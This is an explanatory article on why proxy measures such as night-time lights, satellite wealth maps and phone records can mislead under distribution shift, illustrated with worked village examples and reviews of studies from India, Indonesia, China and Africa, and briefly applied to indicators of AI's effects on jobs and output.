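# How proxy measures of AI's societal impact break under distribution shift

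## What a proxy measure is and how changed conditions break it

A proxy measure is something easy to observe that stands in for a quantity that is hard to observe, called the target. The brightness of a village at night can serve as a proxy for its wealth, and the number of firms that use AI can serve as a proxy for what AI adds to output. Proxies let a government follow a target between censuses, or in places that no interviewer has reached. But the link between proxy and target can differ from one place or year to the next, so a proxy that worked well where researchers built it may mislead somewhere else. Development economists have dealt with this problem for over a decade when estimating poverty from satellite images and phone records. Governments now face it as they look for quick indicators of how AI affects jobs, output and social life.

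### Why governments use proxies, and how researchers build them

Measuring poverty directly requires interviewing households. A main source of such data for poorer countries is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), an international programme. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, estimates that an annual DHS in one country costs US$1.5 to 2 million, and reports that official poverty statistics often come out months or years late. According to the World Bank's *Filling the gaps in survey data for a world free of poverty*, which accompanied the bank's 2024 poverty report, fewer than half of countries had survey data from 2020 or later, and coverage was thinnest in low-income and fragile countries. Satellites still photograph these countries, and phone companies hold records on most people there.

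To build a proxy, researchers start with places where they have ground truth, meaning direct measurements of the target, usually from a survey or census. They pair each measurement with the trace for the same place, fit a rule that turns traces into estimates, and apply the rule where ground truth is missing. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) followed these steps in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* for the 13,985 smallest administrative units of Sri Lanka. Their ground truth was an index of housing, utilities and household assets from the 2012 census. Their traces were call records from two mobile operators and satellite data such as night lights, vegetation and distance to roads. When they ranked units they had left out of the fitting, their best model identified 83% of the poorest quarter by the census index, compared with 45% for night lights alone.

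The ground truth in such an exercise can itself be a proxy. Algama and colleagues compared their asset index with official estimates of consumption poverty, and the index identified 17 of the 25 larger divisions that were poorest by consumption. A model that reproduced the index perfectly would still miss the other eight.

### Three ways for conditions to change

Suppose half the villages in a country are poor, and a satellite can detect only whether a village is lit or dim. It sees lights in 80% of non-poor villages and 20% of poor ones. Let X be the trace (lit or dim) and Y the target (poor or not). The sensing mechanism is the process by which the target leaves its trace in the proxy, which here is everything that makes richer villages brighter. P(X|Y) describes this mechanism, with P(dim|poor) = 0.8 and P(dim|non-poor) = 0.2.

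An analyst can use these numbers in two ways. One is to work out the odds for each village. Half the villages are dim, and four in five of those are poor, so P(poor|dim) = 0.8; by the same arithmetic P(poor|lit) = 0.2. The other is to convert the overall dim share straight into a poverty rate. If p is the share of villages that are poor, then

dim share = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), which gives p = (dim share − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2).

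When half the villages are dim, both routes give the right answer, 50%. They give different answers under distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions in which researchers fitted a proxy and those in which someone uses it. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies these differences by which probabilities change and which stay the same.

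Sometimes the mix of observed traces, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose a ministry chooses villages to visit by brightness alone, so that 70% of those on its list are dim. A dim village on the list is still poor with probability 0.8, because the ministry used no other information to choose it. The village odds therefore still give the correct poverty rate for the list, 62%. The conversion gives 83%, because choosing by brightness has changed the share of poor villages that are dim.

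In prior probability shift the level of the target changes: P(Y) moves while P(X|Y) stays the same. Imagine a richer region under the same satellite, where a fifth of villages are poor and lights work exactly as before. Poor dim villages now make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the total, and non-poor dim villages make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% as well. A dim village is poor with probability 0.5, where the old odds said 0.8. Nothing has gone wrong with the sensor. Bayes' rule,

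P(poor|dim) = P(dim|poor) × P(poor) / P(dim),

has the poverty rate inside it, so odds worked out at one poverty rate are wrong at another. The conversion survives this change: 32% of villages are dim, and (0.32 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.2.

There is a good case for using the conversion where the target causes the trace. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) points out that burning a field changes the satellite image, not the other way round. When one satellite covers both places, the more natural assumption is that P(X|Y) is the same in both, which the paper calls measurement stability. González and colleagues tested the approach on Amazon product reviews, estimating what share of a batch was positive. When that share differed by 50 percentage points between the training and test reviews, counting the reviews that a classifier labelled positive gave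 an estimate that was off by about 17 points on average. Correcting the count with the same formula as the village conversion cut the error to about 9 points, and the best method they tried cut it to below 3. But the conversion is not always the right choice. None of their six methods worked for every type of shift they simulated, and they warn that it is hard to verify in practice that P(X|Y) has not changed.

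The village example shows what happens when that assumption fails. In the first country, where half the villages are poor, an electrification scheme raises the lit share of poor villages from 20% to 50% without making anyone richer. The dim share of all villages falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 35%. The old conversion then gives a poverty rate of (0.35 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 25%, half the true rate. The scheme has changed the sensing mechanism, so P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) have both moved, which González and colleagues class as concept shift. Both the conversion and the old odds for individual villages are now wrong.

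| Situation | Villages that are poor | Villages that are dim | Chance that a dim village is poor | Poverty rate from old village odds | Poverty rate from old conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the analyst fitted the rules | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| List picked by brightness | 62% | 70% | 0.80 | 62% | 83% |
| Richer region | 20% | 32% | 0.50 | 39% | 20% |
| After electrification | 50% | 35% | 0.71 | 41% | 25% |

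In 2005 India's government launched a rural electrification programme that came to cover more than 400,000 villages. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) compared villages just above and just below the programme's population cut-off of 300 people, and districts that joined early with districts that joined late or never. Electricity access and the brightness of villages in satellite data both rose, but economic outcomes changed modestly at most after three to five years. The comparison at the cut-off rules out a gain in consumption per head of more than 2%, and the comparison between districts rules out a gain of more than 8%. Using brightness as a proxy for income would therefore have overstated growth, at least in small villages. For villages of around 2,000 people, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out large gains from full electrification.

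The mistake can't be detected from the satellite data alone, because the dim share would also be 35% if the mechanism had stayed the same and poverty had fallen to 25%. Someone has to visit some villages to tell the two cases apart. González and colleagues say that any attempt to tackle concept shift must include a later phase of learning, possibly from new labelled examples, which here would mean new ground truth from the villages.

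New ground truth is getting scarcer. The DHS lost its American funding in February 2025. *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (Population Reference Bureau, 2026) reports that 15 DHS surveys are under way, largely thanks to a $39 million Gates Foundation grant that ends in 2028. *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), by a United Nations task force, covers the budgets of statistical offices in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 offices for which the questions were relevant, 45 had lost funding since January 2025. The cuts affected 181 surveys, of which about one in six was cancelled and three in ten ran late. Only half the offices approached replied, and the task force treats the figures as indicative. Just over half of the offices with cuts said they were turning, or planned to turn, to administrative,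 citizen or other non-traditional data over the longer term. The cuts are therefore pushing offices towards proxies while reducing the survey data needed to check them.

### Saturation and drift

Saturation is the point past which the target keeps changing but the proxy no longer moves. In the village example, a lit village can double its income and still be a lit village. Saturation can occur without any change in the sensing mechanism. The ceiling can exist from the start and do little harm while most places are below it, then matter a great deal once a region grows rich enough to reach it. Tan and colleagues note that in real maps, saturated lights can smooth over sharp local contrasts and hide pockets of poverty.

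A change in the mechanism can also make poor and non-poor places look alike. After the electrification scheme, an analyst with new ground truth could write a new conversion, (dim share − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), and it would correctly give 50%. But the denominator has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3, so a one-point error in the dim share now moves the poverty estimate by 3.3 points instead of 1.7. If the scheme went on until 80% of poor villages were lit, the denominator would be zero and the lights would carry no information about poverty. González and colleagues had the same problem with their reviews, where 46 of the 100 worst results from the corrected count had a denominator below 0.05.

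Drift is a change over time in what a given reading of the proxy means. Many writers use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably, but a separate word for the gradual case is useful because it is so easy to miss. Suppose the scheme reaches the poor villages slowly, so that the lit share among them rises by five points a year for six years. Under the old conversion, poverty then appears to fall steadily by about four points a year, with no jump to make anyone suspicious. By the end, the probability that a lit village is poor has risen from 0.2 to 0.38.

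### Why a high R² is no safeguard

Researchers usually grade a proxy by R², the share of variation in the target that a prediction explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value for each place, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average everywhere. If poor villages count as 1 and the rest as 0, the village odds have an R² of 0.36 in the country where the analyst calculated them. The same odds have an R² of exactly 0 both in the richer region and after electrification.

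An R² of 0.36 is low, but a higher one would not prevent these errors. If lights were visible in 95% of non-poor villages and only 5% of poor ones, R² would rise to 0.81. If half the poor villages were then electrified as before, the dim share would fall to 27.5%, and the old conversion would give (0.275 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 25%, again falsely indicating that poverty had halved. The higher R² does reduce the error caused by a different poverty level. In the region where a fifth of villages are poor, a dim village is poor with probability 0.83, compared with the 0.95 implied by the old odds. But where only one village in twenty is poor, the probability falls back to 0.5. R² measures how closely X and Y were related in the fitting data. It contains no information about how common poverty is in the next region or what an electricity company will do next year.

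Testing on held-out places helps only as far as those places resemble the ones where the proxy will be used. Algama and colleagues found that the share of poor units identified was 4.1 percentage points higher when they held out units at random, which leaves close neighbours in the fitting data, than when they held out whole divisions. The gap was modest, but both tests stayed within one country and one period. Accuracy can fall much further when a proxy is used in a new country. Tan and colleagues list a 2025 study of Ethiopia, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda in which R² fell from 0.72 to 0.78 down to 0.40 to 0.54 when the models predicted for a country outside the fitting data.

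Even without any shift, a model with a good R² can make large errors in particular places, because R² measures accuracy relative to guessing the average. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, fitted a satellite model to about 70,000 African neighbourhoods and reached an R² of 0.75 on a 0-to-100 wealth index. They then gave each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The median range was 28.7 points wide, roughly the difference between a home with basic floors and few durable goods and one with a television and a refrigerator. They set the widths using a calibration sample, a group of neighbourhoods with known wealth that they kept aside to measure the model's errors. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if new neighbourhoods are exchangeable with that sample, meaning that they could just as well have been drawn from it, and distribution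 shift breaks that condition.

Indicators of AI's effects raise the same question, because an analyst again observes a trace and wants to measure a target. The trace may be a rating of an occupation's tasks, a log of what people ask a chatbot to do, or a count of reported incidents, and the target may be jobs lost, output gained or harm done. A link between AI use and job loss that holds among software firms may fail in hospitals, where AI use and job loss are both at different levels. A price cut or a new model can multiply use of a product without changing what its users produce, much as the electrification scheme lit up villages without making anyone richer. Ground truth is also harder to get. An interviewer can see whether a household owns a refrigerator, but counting a job as lost to AI requires judging whether it would have survived without AI.

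## Night lights as a measure of economic output

Satellites have recorded the Earth's lights at night for about fifty years. Economists use the brightness of a place as a proxy for its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces. Most evening consumption and much investment need light, so a place should grow brighter as it grows richer. The images cover every country in small squares, so researchers can estimate output for cities and districts that have no GDP figures.

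### From brightness to a growth rate

The oldest usable images come from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), whose satellites showed US Air Force pilots where the clouds were. *Night Lights in Economics* (Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson, 2020) recounts that the images were at first thrown away at the end of each day, and that the digital archive begins only in 1992. Most economists who use the data took it up after *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) showed how to combine lights with official statistics.

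Their method treats official figures and lights as two imperfect measures of the same thing. Let y be the true growth of GDP, z the growth that the statistical office reports, and x the growth of lights:

z = y + error in the accounts

x = βy + error in the lights

β is the sensing mechanism reduced to one number, the percentage by which lights grow when GDP grows by 1%. A user of the data wants to go the other way, from lights to GDP, and so estimates how much reported GDP rises when lights rise by 1%. This figure is the GDP-lights elasticity. For 188 countries between 1992 and 2008, it was about 0.3.

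The last step is to average official growth with the growth predicted from lights. For countries with poor accounts, Henderson and colleagues give the two roughly equal weight. If a country reports growth of 6% while its lights grow by 10%, the growth predicted from lights is 3% and the combined estimate is 4.5%. Their estimates differ from official figures by up to three percentage points a year. In the 2010 draft of the paper, they noted that lights add little where national accounts are good. They also stated that the averaging assumes errors in the lights data are unrelated to errors in the accounts. This is plausible because the satellite data are collected independently of the national statistical office.

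Xi Chen and William Nordhaus were more cautious about a similar method they published in 2011. They thought lights were likely to add value only in the countries with the worst statistics, which had less than 9% of the world's people. They also warned that lights do not give reliable estimates for areas with little output per square kilometre. The more optimistic paper had over twice as many citations as theirs by mid-2019, according to a review by Gibson and colleagues.

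The fit between lights and growth was also weaker than it first appeared. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, reanalyzed the 2012 data and found that the reported R² of 0.77 fell to 0.21 when they excluded the variation explained by a separate term for each year. Lights are much better at showing which places are rich than which are growing. Gibson (2020), in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, cites US data in which lights explain 70% of the differences in GDP between states but less than 4% of the differences in their annual growth.

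### Faults in the first satellites

The DMSP sensors were bad at measuring bright places. They amplified light about a million times to make moonlit clouds visible, and they had little memory, so they stored brightness as a whole number from 0 to 63. They also recorded anything brighter as 63, a form of saturation known as top-coding. In *Top Lights*, Bluhm and Krause (2018) compared a sample of lit squares with images taken at a less sensitive setting and found some that were more than 30 times brighter than the top of the scale. In the 2013 DMSP image of London, 77% of squares have the value 63, and Heathrow looks no brighter than its surroundings. The brightest parts of London and Oxford have the same value in the DMSP data, but a newer sensor shows that London's is three times as bright.

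DMSP images are blurred, so some light appears in the wrong place. When the sensor viewed the ground at an angle, it collected light from a large ellipse but assigned all of it to a small square in the middle. The onboard computer then merged these squares into blocks of 25 to save memory. Position errors averaging about 3 km spread the light further. The Tanzanian town of Bagamoyo covers 55 square kilometres in DMSP images but 11 in newer ones. This hardly matters for a whole country, but a study of villages may attribute one village's lights to its neighbour.

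The satellites also had no on-board calibration, so the same reading could represent different levels of brightness on different nights. The sensors increased amplification as the moon waned and did not record the setting. Annual averages might have evened this out if each had used a similar set of nights, but in Africa the average number of usable nights ranged from 15 in one satellite's year to 75 in another's. Readings also differed between successive satellites. Sicily had a stable population and there was little reason for its lighting to change, yet one satellite's reading for 2010 was 32% higher than another's for 2009. At an elasticity of 0.3, that difference would look like economic growth of nearly 10% in a year.

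Henderson and colleagues included a term for each year to remove any change common to all countries. This does not remove a lasting difference between two satellites in orbit in the same year. Gibson and colleagues found statistically significant differences of this kind in 156 of 179 countries.

### What the newer satellites changed

Since April 2012, a better instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), has recorded night lights. It has onboard calibration, resolves detail about 45 times finer, and can measure bright and dim places at once. In *A Test of DMPS and VIIRS Night Lights Data for Estimating GDP*, Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2019) compared it with the older instrument in Indonesia, one of the few developing countries with reliable GDP figures for small areas. They used 497 units, 98 of them cities and 399 mainly rural.

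| | Elasticity, all 497 units | Elasticity, rural units | Elasticity, cities | R² in cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMSP, 2011–12 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.11 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| VIIRS, 2015–16 | 0.18 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.94 | 0.68 |

These elasticities describe differences between places, not changes in one place over time. In cities, both sensors gave the same elasticity, but VIIRS left half as much of the variation in GDP unexplained as DMSP did. Neither sensor was useful in rural areas, where the units that appeared brighter in DMSP data had lower GDP.

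The Indonesian test compared the two sensors using data from different years. Gibson avoided this problem in a study of almost 300 European regions by building a VIIRS estimate for 2013, a year that DMSP also covered. VIIRS explained 43% of the variation in regional GDP and DMSP explained 30%. After allowing for differences between countries, the figures were 76% and 46%. Across all his comparisons, including those weighted by population, VIIRS explained on average about 80% more of the variation than DMSP did.

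He also found that blurring and top-coding make places look more alike in DMSP data than they are. A region that is 10% brighter than another in VIIRS data is only about 7% brighter in DMSP data, so a study that uses DMSP brightness as its outcome will understate the effect of a policy by about a quarter. DMSP also understates inequality between regions. Europe's Theil index, which is sensitive to differences at the top, was 0.26 with DMSP and 0.54 with VIIRS.

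Researchers who need data from before 2012 can't switch to VIIRS, so Bluhm and Krause devised a correction for top-coding. They argue that the world's brightest lights follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern often found in top incomes, in which a few values are enormous. The procedure takes every square with a reading of 55 or more, ranks these squares using images from the less sensitive setting, and gives each one a new value from the Pareto curve according to its rank. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating the Global South*, use a version in which the share of these squares brighter than a value v is approximately

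(55 / v)^1.5

so about one in ten is brighter than 255. In Bluhm and Krause's corrected data, the brightest 4% of squares hold 32% of the world's light, nearly double their share before. The correction also reversed a finding about Africa. In the original data, secondary cities were growing faster than each country's largest city, and in the corrected data the largest cities were growing faster.

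But the new values come from an assumed curve, and the correction does not remove the blurring. In Europe it closed only a third of the gap between the two sensors' Theil indices, and slightly less in the densely populated regions where top-coding is worst. In Jakarta the corrected map still did not show the country's main cargo port, which is clear in the VIIRS data.

DMSP passed over in the evening for most of its life, while its replacement, VIIRS, passes at about 1.30 a.m., when most shops and homes are dark. The two therefore record different lights, and a researcher who joins the two series may mistake the change of instrument for a change in the economy.

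### Farmland stays dark

The poor results for rural Indonesia could have come from weak sensors or from the nature of rural work. In a test in dark wilderness, DMSP satellites detected a bank of 1,000-watt warehouse lamps on only half the nights, even though shields directed the light upwards. There is also good reason to suspect the work, because a farmer can harvest more grain without using more light at night.

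In Vanuatu, seasonal jobs in New Zealand raised migrants' incomes by up to 40%, and census data show that more households in their home areas began using electric light. In their review, Gibson and colleagues found no sign of this in either satellite's data. They also describe a study of about 150 countries in which lights rose with GDP where farming made up less than a fifth of output, but fell as GDP rose where farming made up more.

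Gibson, Zhang and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Limits to Measuring Rural Economic Activity and Household Well-being from Space*. They compared DMSP and VIIRS with two Chinese satellites that pass over at about 9 p.m. and resolve far smaller areas. If weak sensors were the problem, the newest data should have given the best predictions. They did not do so for farm output, poverty status or local government revenue across 1,460 rural Chinese counties, or in 265 townships, where sharper images should have helped most. Population density mattered much more. Lights, together with data on climate and land cover, explained 47% of the variation in poverty rates among densely populated townships and 19% among sparsely populated ones.

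Better sensors have largely fixed top-coding and blurring, but they have done little to improve estimates of output on farmland. The exercise covered one country at one point in time and used only night images. Daytime images, which show roofs, roads and fields, may work better.

### A borrowed conversion rate

In November 2016 the Indian government abruptly cancelled its high-value banknotes, a measure known as demonetization. Official GDP figures for districts did not exist, so Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2020) turned to VIIRS. According to Gibson, Kim and Li, they estimated that the shock reduced luminosity by 12 percentage points, and then borrowed the elasticity of 0.3 from Henderson and colleagues:

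0.3 × 12 = 3.6

They concluded that output had fallen by 3.6 percentage points.

Gibson, Kim and Li object to multiplying the 12 by the 0.3. The 12 came from quarterly VIIRS readings for Indian districts in 2016 and 2017, while the 0.3 came from annual DMSP readings for whole countries between 1992 and 2008. Multiplying them assumes that the elasticity is the same for districts and countries, for quarters and years, and for both sensors, which the previous section called measurement stability.

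The equations above already give one reason for doubt. The elasticity that a researcher estimates from noisy lights is

(1/β) × β²σ_y² / (β²σ_y² + σ_x²)

where σ_y² is the variance of true growth and σ_x² is the variance of the error in the lights. The second factor shrinks as the sensor gets noisier. If the noise is as large as the signal, it is one half, and the elasticity is half of what a perfect sensor would give. A new satellite can thus change the elasticity while the economy behaves exactly as before. For Chinese counties between 2012 and 2019, Gibson, Kim and Li got 0.05 from an extended DMSP series and 0.18 from VIIRS.

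The size of the area also matters. The table below applies their VIIRS elasticities for 2012 to 2019 to the same 12-point fall in Indian lights.

| Where the elasticity comes from | Elasticity | Implied loss of output in India (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 188 countries, DMSP, 1992–2008 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Chinese provinces | 0.660 | 7.9 |
| Chinese counties | 0.184 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian provinces | 0.093 | 1.1 |
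| Indonesian districts | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| US states | 0.066 | 0.8 |
| US counties | 0.176 | 2.1 |

These figures show how much of the 3.6 depended on the choice of multiplier. None of them is an estimate for India, and Gibson, Kim and Li do not offer one. Adding counties together raised the elasticity in China and lowered it in the United States, so researchers have no standard adjustment to apply. The direction of the change depends on whether lights respond to growth more strongly in cities than elsewhere.

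Temporary shocks are especially hard to measure with night lights, because satellites detect the street lamps of a new suburb but not a restaurant closing early. In American counties, GDP moved with the lit area (an elasticity of 0.27) but hardly at all with the brightness of places already lit (0.03). If lights in India mostly dimmed rather than went out, even the lower elasticities in the table could be too high.

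Chodorow-Reich and colleagues followed normal practice in borrowing an elasticity. Gibson, Kim and Li list 20 studies that borrowed one, many of them in leading journals, with an average value of 0.41. They estimate that the right figure for Chinese counties and Indonesian districts is about 0.1. Borrowing had some support at the time because earlier work had found elasticities of 0.3 to 0.4 for both countries and large regions, but few researchers had checked smaller areas. The objection does not undermine the first half of the Indian study, which found that lights fell more where the shock was greater. That is evidence of economic harm, even if nobody can say how much.

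### Street lamps that change while the economy does not

Cities around the world are replacing older street lamps with light-emitting diodes (LEDs). White LEDs give off much of their light as blue, which VIIRS does not detect, so a street's reading can fall even if the street looks just as bright to a pedestrian. Well-shielded LEDs also send less light upwards. If a city's reading fell by 10% for these reasons, an estimate using an elasticity of 0.3 would show a false 3% fall in output. Because cities replace lamps district by district over several years, the estimates would drift gradually away from actual output.

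American data fit this account. Gibson, Kim and Li report that luminosity in the United States fell on every sensor and in every period they examined, while GDP grew by about 2% a year. They suggest LEDs and growing concern about light pollution as possible causes, but they did not separate the two or measure the effect of either. To do so, someone would need to compare readings before and after a city changed its lamps with readings from similar cities that had not yet changed theirs. Lighting departments record when lamps are changed, so this check would be fairly easy to run before using lights to track a city's growth.

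### Repairing the record

Chiovelli and colleagues built a single series for 1992 to 2023 by correcting the DMSP data and joining it to the VIIRS data. They first applied a published adjustment that uses overlapping years to make readings from different DMSP satellites comparable, and then applied the Pareto correction. To remove blurring, they looked at lit squares next to dark areas, estimated how much of their light came from brighter neighbours, and subtracted that amount everywhere. This raised the share of the world's squares that were dark in 2012 from 88% to 91%.

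The researchers joined the two records by degrading the newer VIIRS data to match the older DMSP data. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2013, when both satellites were working, to predict what DMSP would have recorded from what VIIRS did record. They tested the approach by training it on 2012 data and predicting 2013. The typical error was 1.5 points on the 63-point scale, compared with 3.3 for an earlier method. The model identified 95% of the lit squares, but nearly half of the squares it labelled as lit were dark.

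In the repaired series, lights and GDP are very strongly related across countries. Among 173 countries, a 1% difference in lights goes with a difference of about 0.85% in GDP, and the R² is about 0.9. For changes over time within countries, the elasticity is 0.27 for 1992 to 2019 and 0.24 for 1992 to 2013, a little below the original 0.3. The repairs made little difference at the country level because errors in individual squares largely cancel out.

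Flaws in the night-light data matter more for small areas. Chiovelli and colleagues matched lights to household surveys in 34 African countries, using squares 28 km wide. The unrepaired data mostly showed no reliable link between a square becoming lit and its households becoming wealthier, while the repaired data showed a small one. Lit squares were about one standard deviation wealthier than dark ones, but squares that turned from dark to lit gained only about 0.05 of a standard deviation, so using the first figure to estimate the benefit of becoming lit would overstate it about twentyfold.

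Repairing night-light data cannot recover economic activity that the satellites never detected. Huber and Mayoral (2024), in *Economic Development in Pixels*, calculate that 51% of people in sub-Saharan Africa lived in grid squares where satellites detected no light in 2018, and that household consumption varied widely among those squares. They estimated consumption with a model trained on household surveys, then reran two well-known studies of African institutions using these estimates instead of lights. The first study had found that areas with centralised kingdoms before colonial rule are richer today, but this effect disappeared. The second had found that national institutions make little difference near borders, but the rerun showed a large effect.

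Chiovelli and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original papers, reran the same two studies with night-lights data corrected for blurring and top-coding. They largely confirmed the original findings, although the effect of national institutions became somewhat clearer. This shows that the findings hold after the correction, but not that lights measured development correctly in the first place. On the other side, Huber and Mayoral's consumption figures are themselves predictions based partly on night lights, and they also needed correction. Only direct surveys of the areas in dispute could settle the disagreement.

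### Lights as a check on official figures

Despite these faults, night lights have an advantage over most economic statistics because governments can't easily falsify them. A finance ministry can simply change a growth figure, but to raise the country's measured luminosity it would have to produce more light. *Transportation infrastructure and economic growth*, a study of the Yangtze River Delta, notes that Chinese local governments tend to inflate GDP because their superiors judge them by it, and gives this as a reason to use lights instead. Chiovelli and colleagues cite work by Luis Martinez (2022) on the GDP figures of autocracies and conclude that lights appear to help correct the inflated statistics that non-democratic governments often produce.

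Suppose that 10% more light goes with 3% more reported GDP in democracies and with 4% more in autocracies. Autocracies may be exaggerating their growth by a third, or lights may respond differently to growth in those countries, perhaps because they farm more or build their cities differently. Since elasticities differ so much between China, Indonesia and the United States, researchers need to rule out the second explanation before accusing a government of lying. One way is to check whether the gap widens when officials have more to gain from a high figure, since there is no reason to expect the economy's use of light to change at the same time.

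Inflated GDP figures also make it harder to test how well night lights measure output. Gibson, Kim and Li used official county GDP as the true value when they calculated the Chinese elasticities, so if local officials exaggerated it, the elasticities are wrong too. This is partly why they included the United States, where the accounts are good but lights and output have been moving in opposite directions.

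## Wealth maps made from daytime satellite images

Daytime satellite images can show differences between farming villages that all look dark at night. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) to estimate household wealth from these images.

### Training a network on survey villages

In most of this work, models predict an asset index, which measures possessions and housing, not income. DHS interviewers ask each household about 15 items, such as electricity, a refrigerator, a car, and the material of the floor and roof. The survey programme combines the answers into one score, using the weights that best capture the differences between households. Researchers then average the scores of the households interviewed in each village and train a model to predict that average from an image.

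Surveys cover too few villages to train an image network from scratch. Nigeria's survey covered 899 places, while such networks usually learn from millions of pictures. In *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*, Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) first trained the network on an easier task with almost unlimited examples, which was to predict from daytime images how bright each place was at night. To do this well, the network had to pick out features that go with economic activity, such as roads and dense buildings. The team then fitted a simple formula linking the network's numerical summary of each image to survey data from five African countries. Computer scientists call this technique transfer learning (Stanford News, *Africa from space*, 2016). The estimates explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic outcomes.

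In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained networks directly on survey measures of wealth in 23 African countries, using both daytime images and night lights. Their models explained about 67% of the variation in wealth on average.

Chi, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries*, extended the approach to 135 countries, which they divided into 19.1 million populated squares 2.4 km wide. They trained a model on 66,819 villages in 56 countries and described each village with 112 numbers. A hundred of these came from satellite images, processed by a neural network that had been trained to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. The other twelve covered features such as roads, elevation, rainfall and phone connectivity, with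 the connectivity data coming from Facebook.

Connectivity measures made up five of the ten most important inputs, and models that used only satellite data were less accurate, so the wealth map is partly a map of phone and internet use. A new phone mast could raise a village's estimated wealth without making anyone there richer, just as the electrification scheme in the first section did with lights.

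### Why one map has several scores

Chi and colleagues report that their model explains 56 to 70% of the variation in wealth, depending on how they tested it. In the simplest test, they divided a country's villages at random into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. As Algama and colleagues found in Sri Lanka, a random split can make a model look more accurate than it is. Chi and colleagues give the example of a town that covers two adjacent squares, one in the training data and the other in the test. The model can score well by recognising the town and predicting the wealth it learned from the first square.

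To prevent this, they also ran a spatial test, in which they picked a random point in a country, trained on the squares nearest to it and tested on those furthest away. This test gave the 56%, and they used it for most of their analysis because they considered it the most conservative. They also left out one country at a time and trained on the other 55.

The right test depends on what the map is for. A ministry filling the gaps between surveyed villages will usually have survey data nearby, so a random split imitates its task fairly well. But Nigeria's 2018–19 living standards survey left out Borno State because of insecurity, so the spatial test is a better guide for anyone mapping Borno. For a country with no survey, the test that leaves out whole countries is the closest match.

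The score also depends on which countries are included. When Chi and colleagues restricted their model to the 23 African countries that Yeh and colleagues had studied, and left out one country at a time, it explained 71% of the variation. That is the figure to compare with the earlier 67%, because the countries were the same and the test was similar. When models trained in a single country were applied to others, they were most accurate in neighbouring countries and in similar ones.

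Chi and colleagues then compared their map with surveys and censuses that had played no part in training.

| Independent data | Areas compared | Variation in wealth explained |
|---|---|---|
| Censuses in 15 countries | Districts, within each country | 86% on average |
| Togo, 2018–19 survey | Cantons | 84% |
| Togo, 2018–19 survey | 2.4 km squares | 76% |
| Nigeria, 2018–19 survey | Local government areas | 71% |
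| Nigeria, 2018–19 survey | 2.4 km squares | 50% |
| Kenya, 2018 survey of three small areas | 2.4 km squares | 21% |

The map was more accurate for larger areas, where errors in individual squares partly cancel out. Kenya was the hardest test, partly because the charity that ran the survey used a poverty score that was not strictly a measure of wealth. The three areas were also small and fairly uniform. Because R² is a relative measure, it falls when the places are similar, even if the errors stay the same size. Halving the variation would cut an R² of 0.7 to 0.4:

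1 − 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.4

An aid agency choosing between neighbouring villages faces the same situation as in the Kenyan case, and it can learn little from a national score about how well the map will work.

### Telling town from country

Towns are usually richer than the countryside, and they are easy to recognise from above. A model can therefore earn a respectable national score without detecting much else. Suppose half the places in a country are towns and half are villages, and that towns are on average 20 points richer on some wealth scale. Within each group, wealth has a standard deviation of 10 points. A map that gave every town the same value and every village the same lower value would have an R² of

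(0.25 × 20²) / (0.25 × 20² + 10²) = 0.5

for the whole country. Among towns alone, or villages alone, its R² would be zero.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, measured how much this problem affects real maps. They applied one standard method to ten countries: Colombia, Honduras, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and the United States. In each country they trained a model on a random 75% of places, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. They scored the models by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order of places from poor to rich matches the true order and 0 when the two are unrelated.

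The rank correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 for whole countries, from 0.51 to 0.74 among urban places, and from 0.40 to 0.82 among rural ones. In each country, accuracy was well below the national figure in at least one of the two groups. The models did better in urban places in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and better in rural places in the other seven countries.

The maps detect some differences within towns and within the countryside, but much of their apparent skill comes from telling the two apart. In eight of the countries, a model trained only to predict whether a place was urban came within 0.07 to 0.26 of the wealth model's rank correlation. The exceptions were India and the United States, where wealth and urbanisation were much less closely linked, with a correlation of about 0.3 compared with 0.51 to 0.77 elsewhere. A model that relies on this link will do worse in a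 country where many city-dwellers are poor.

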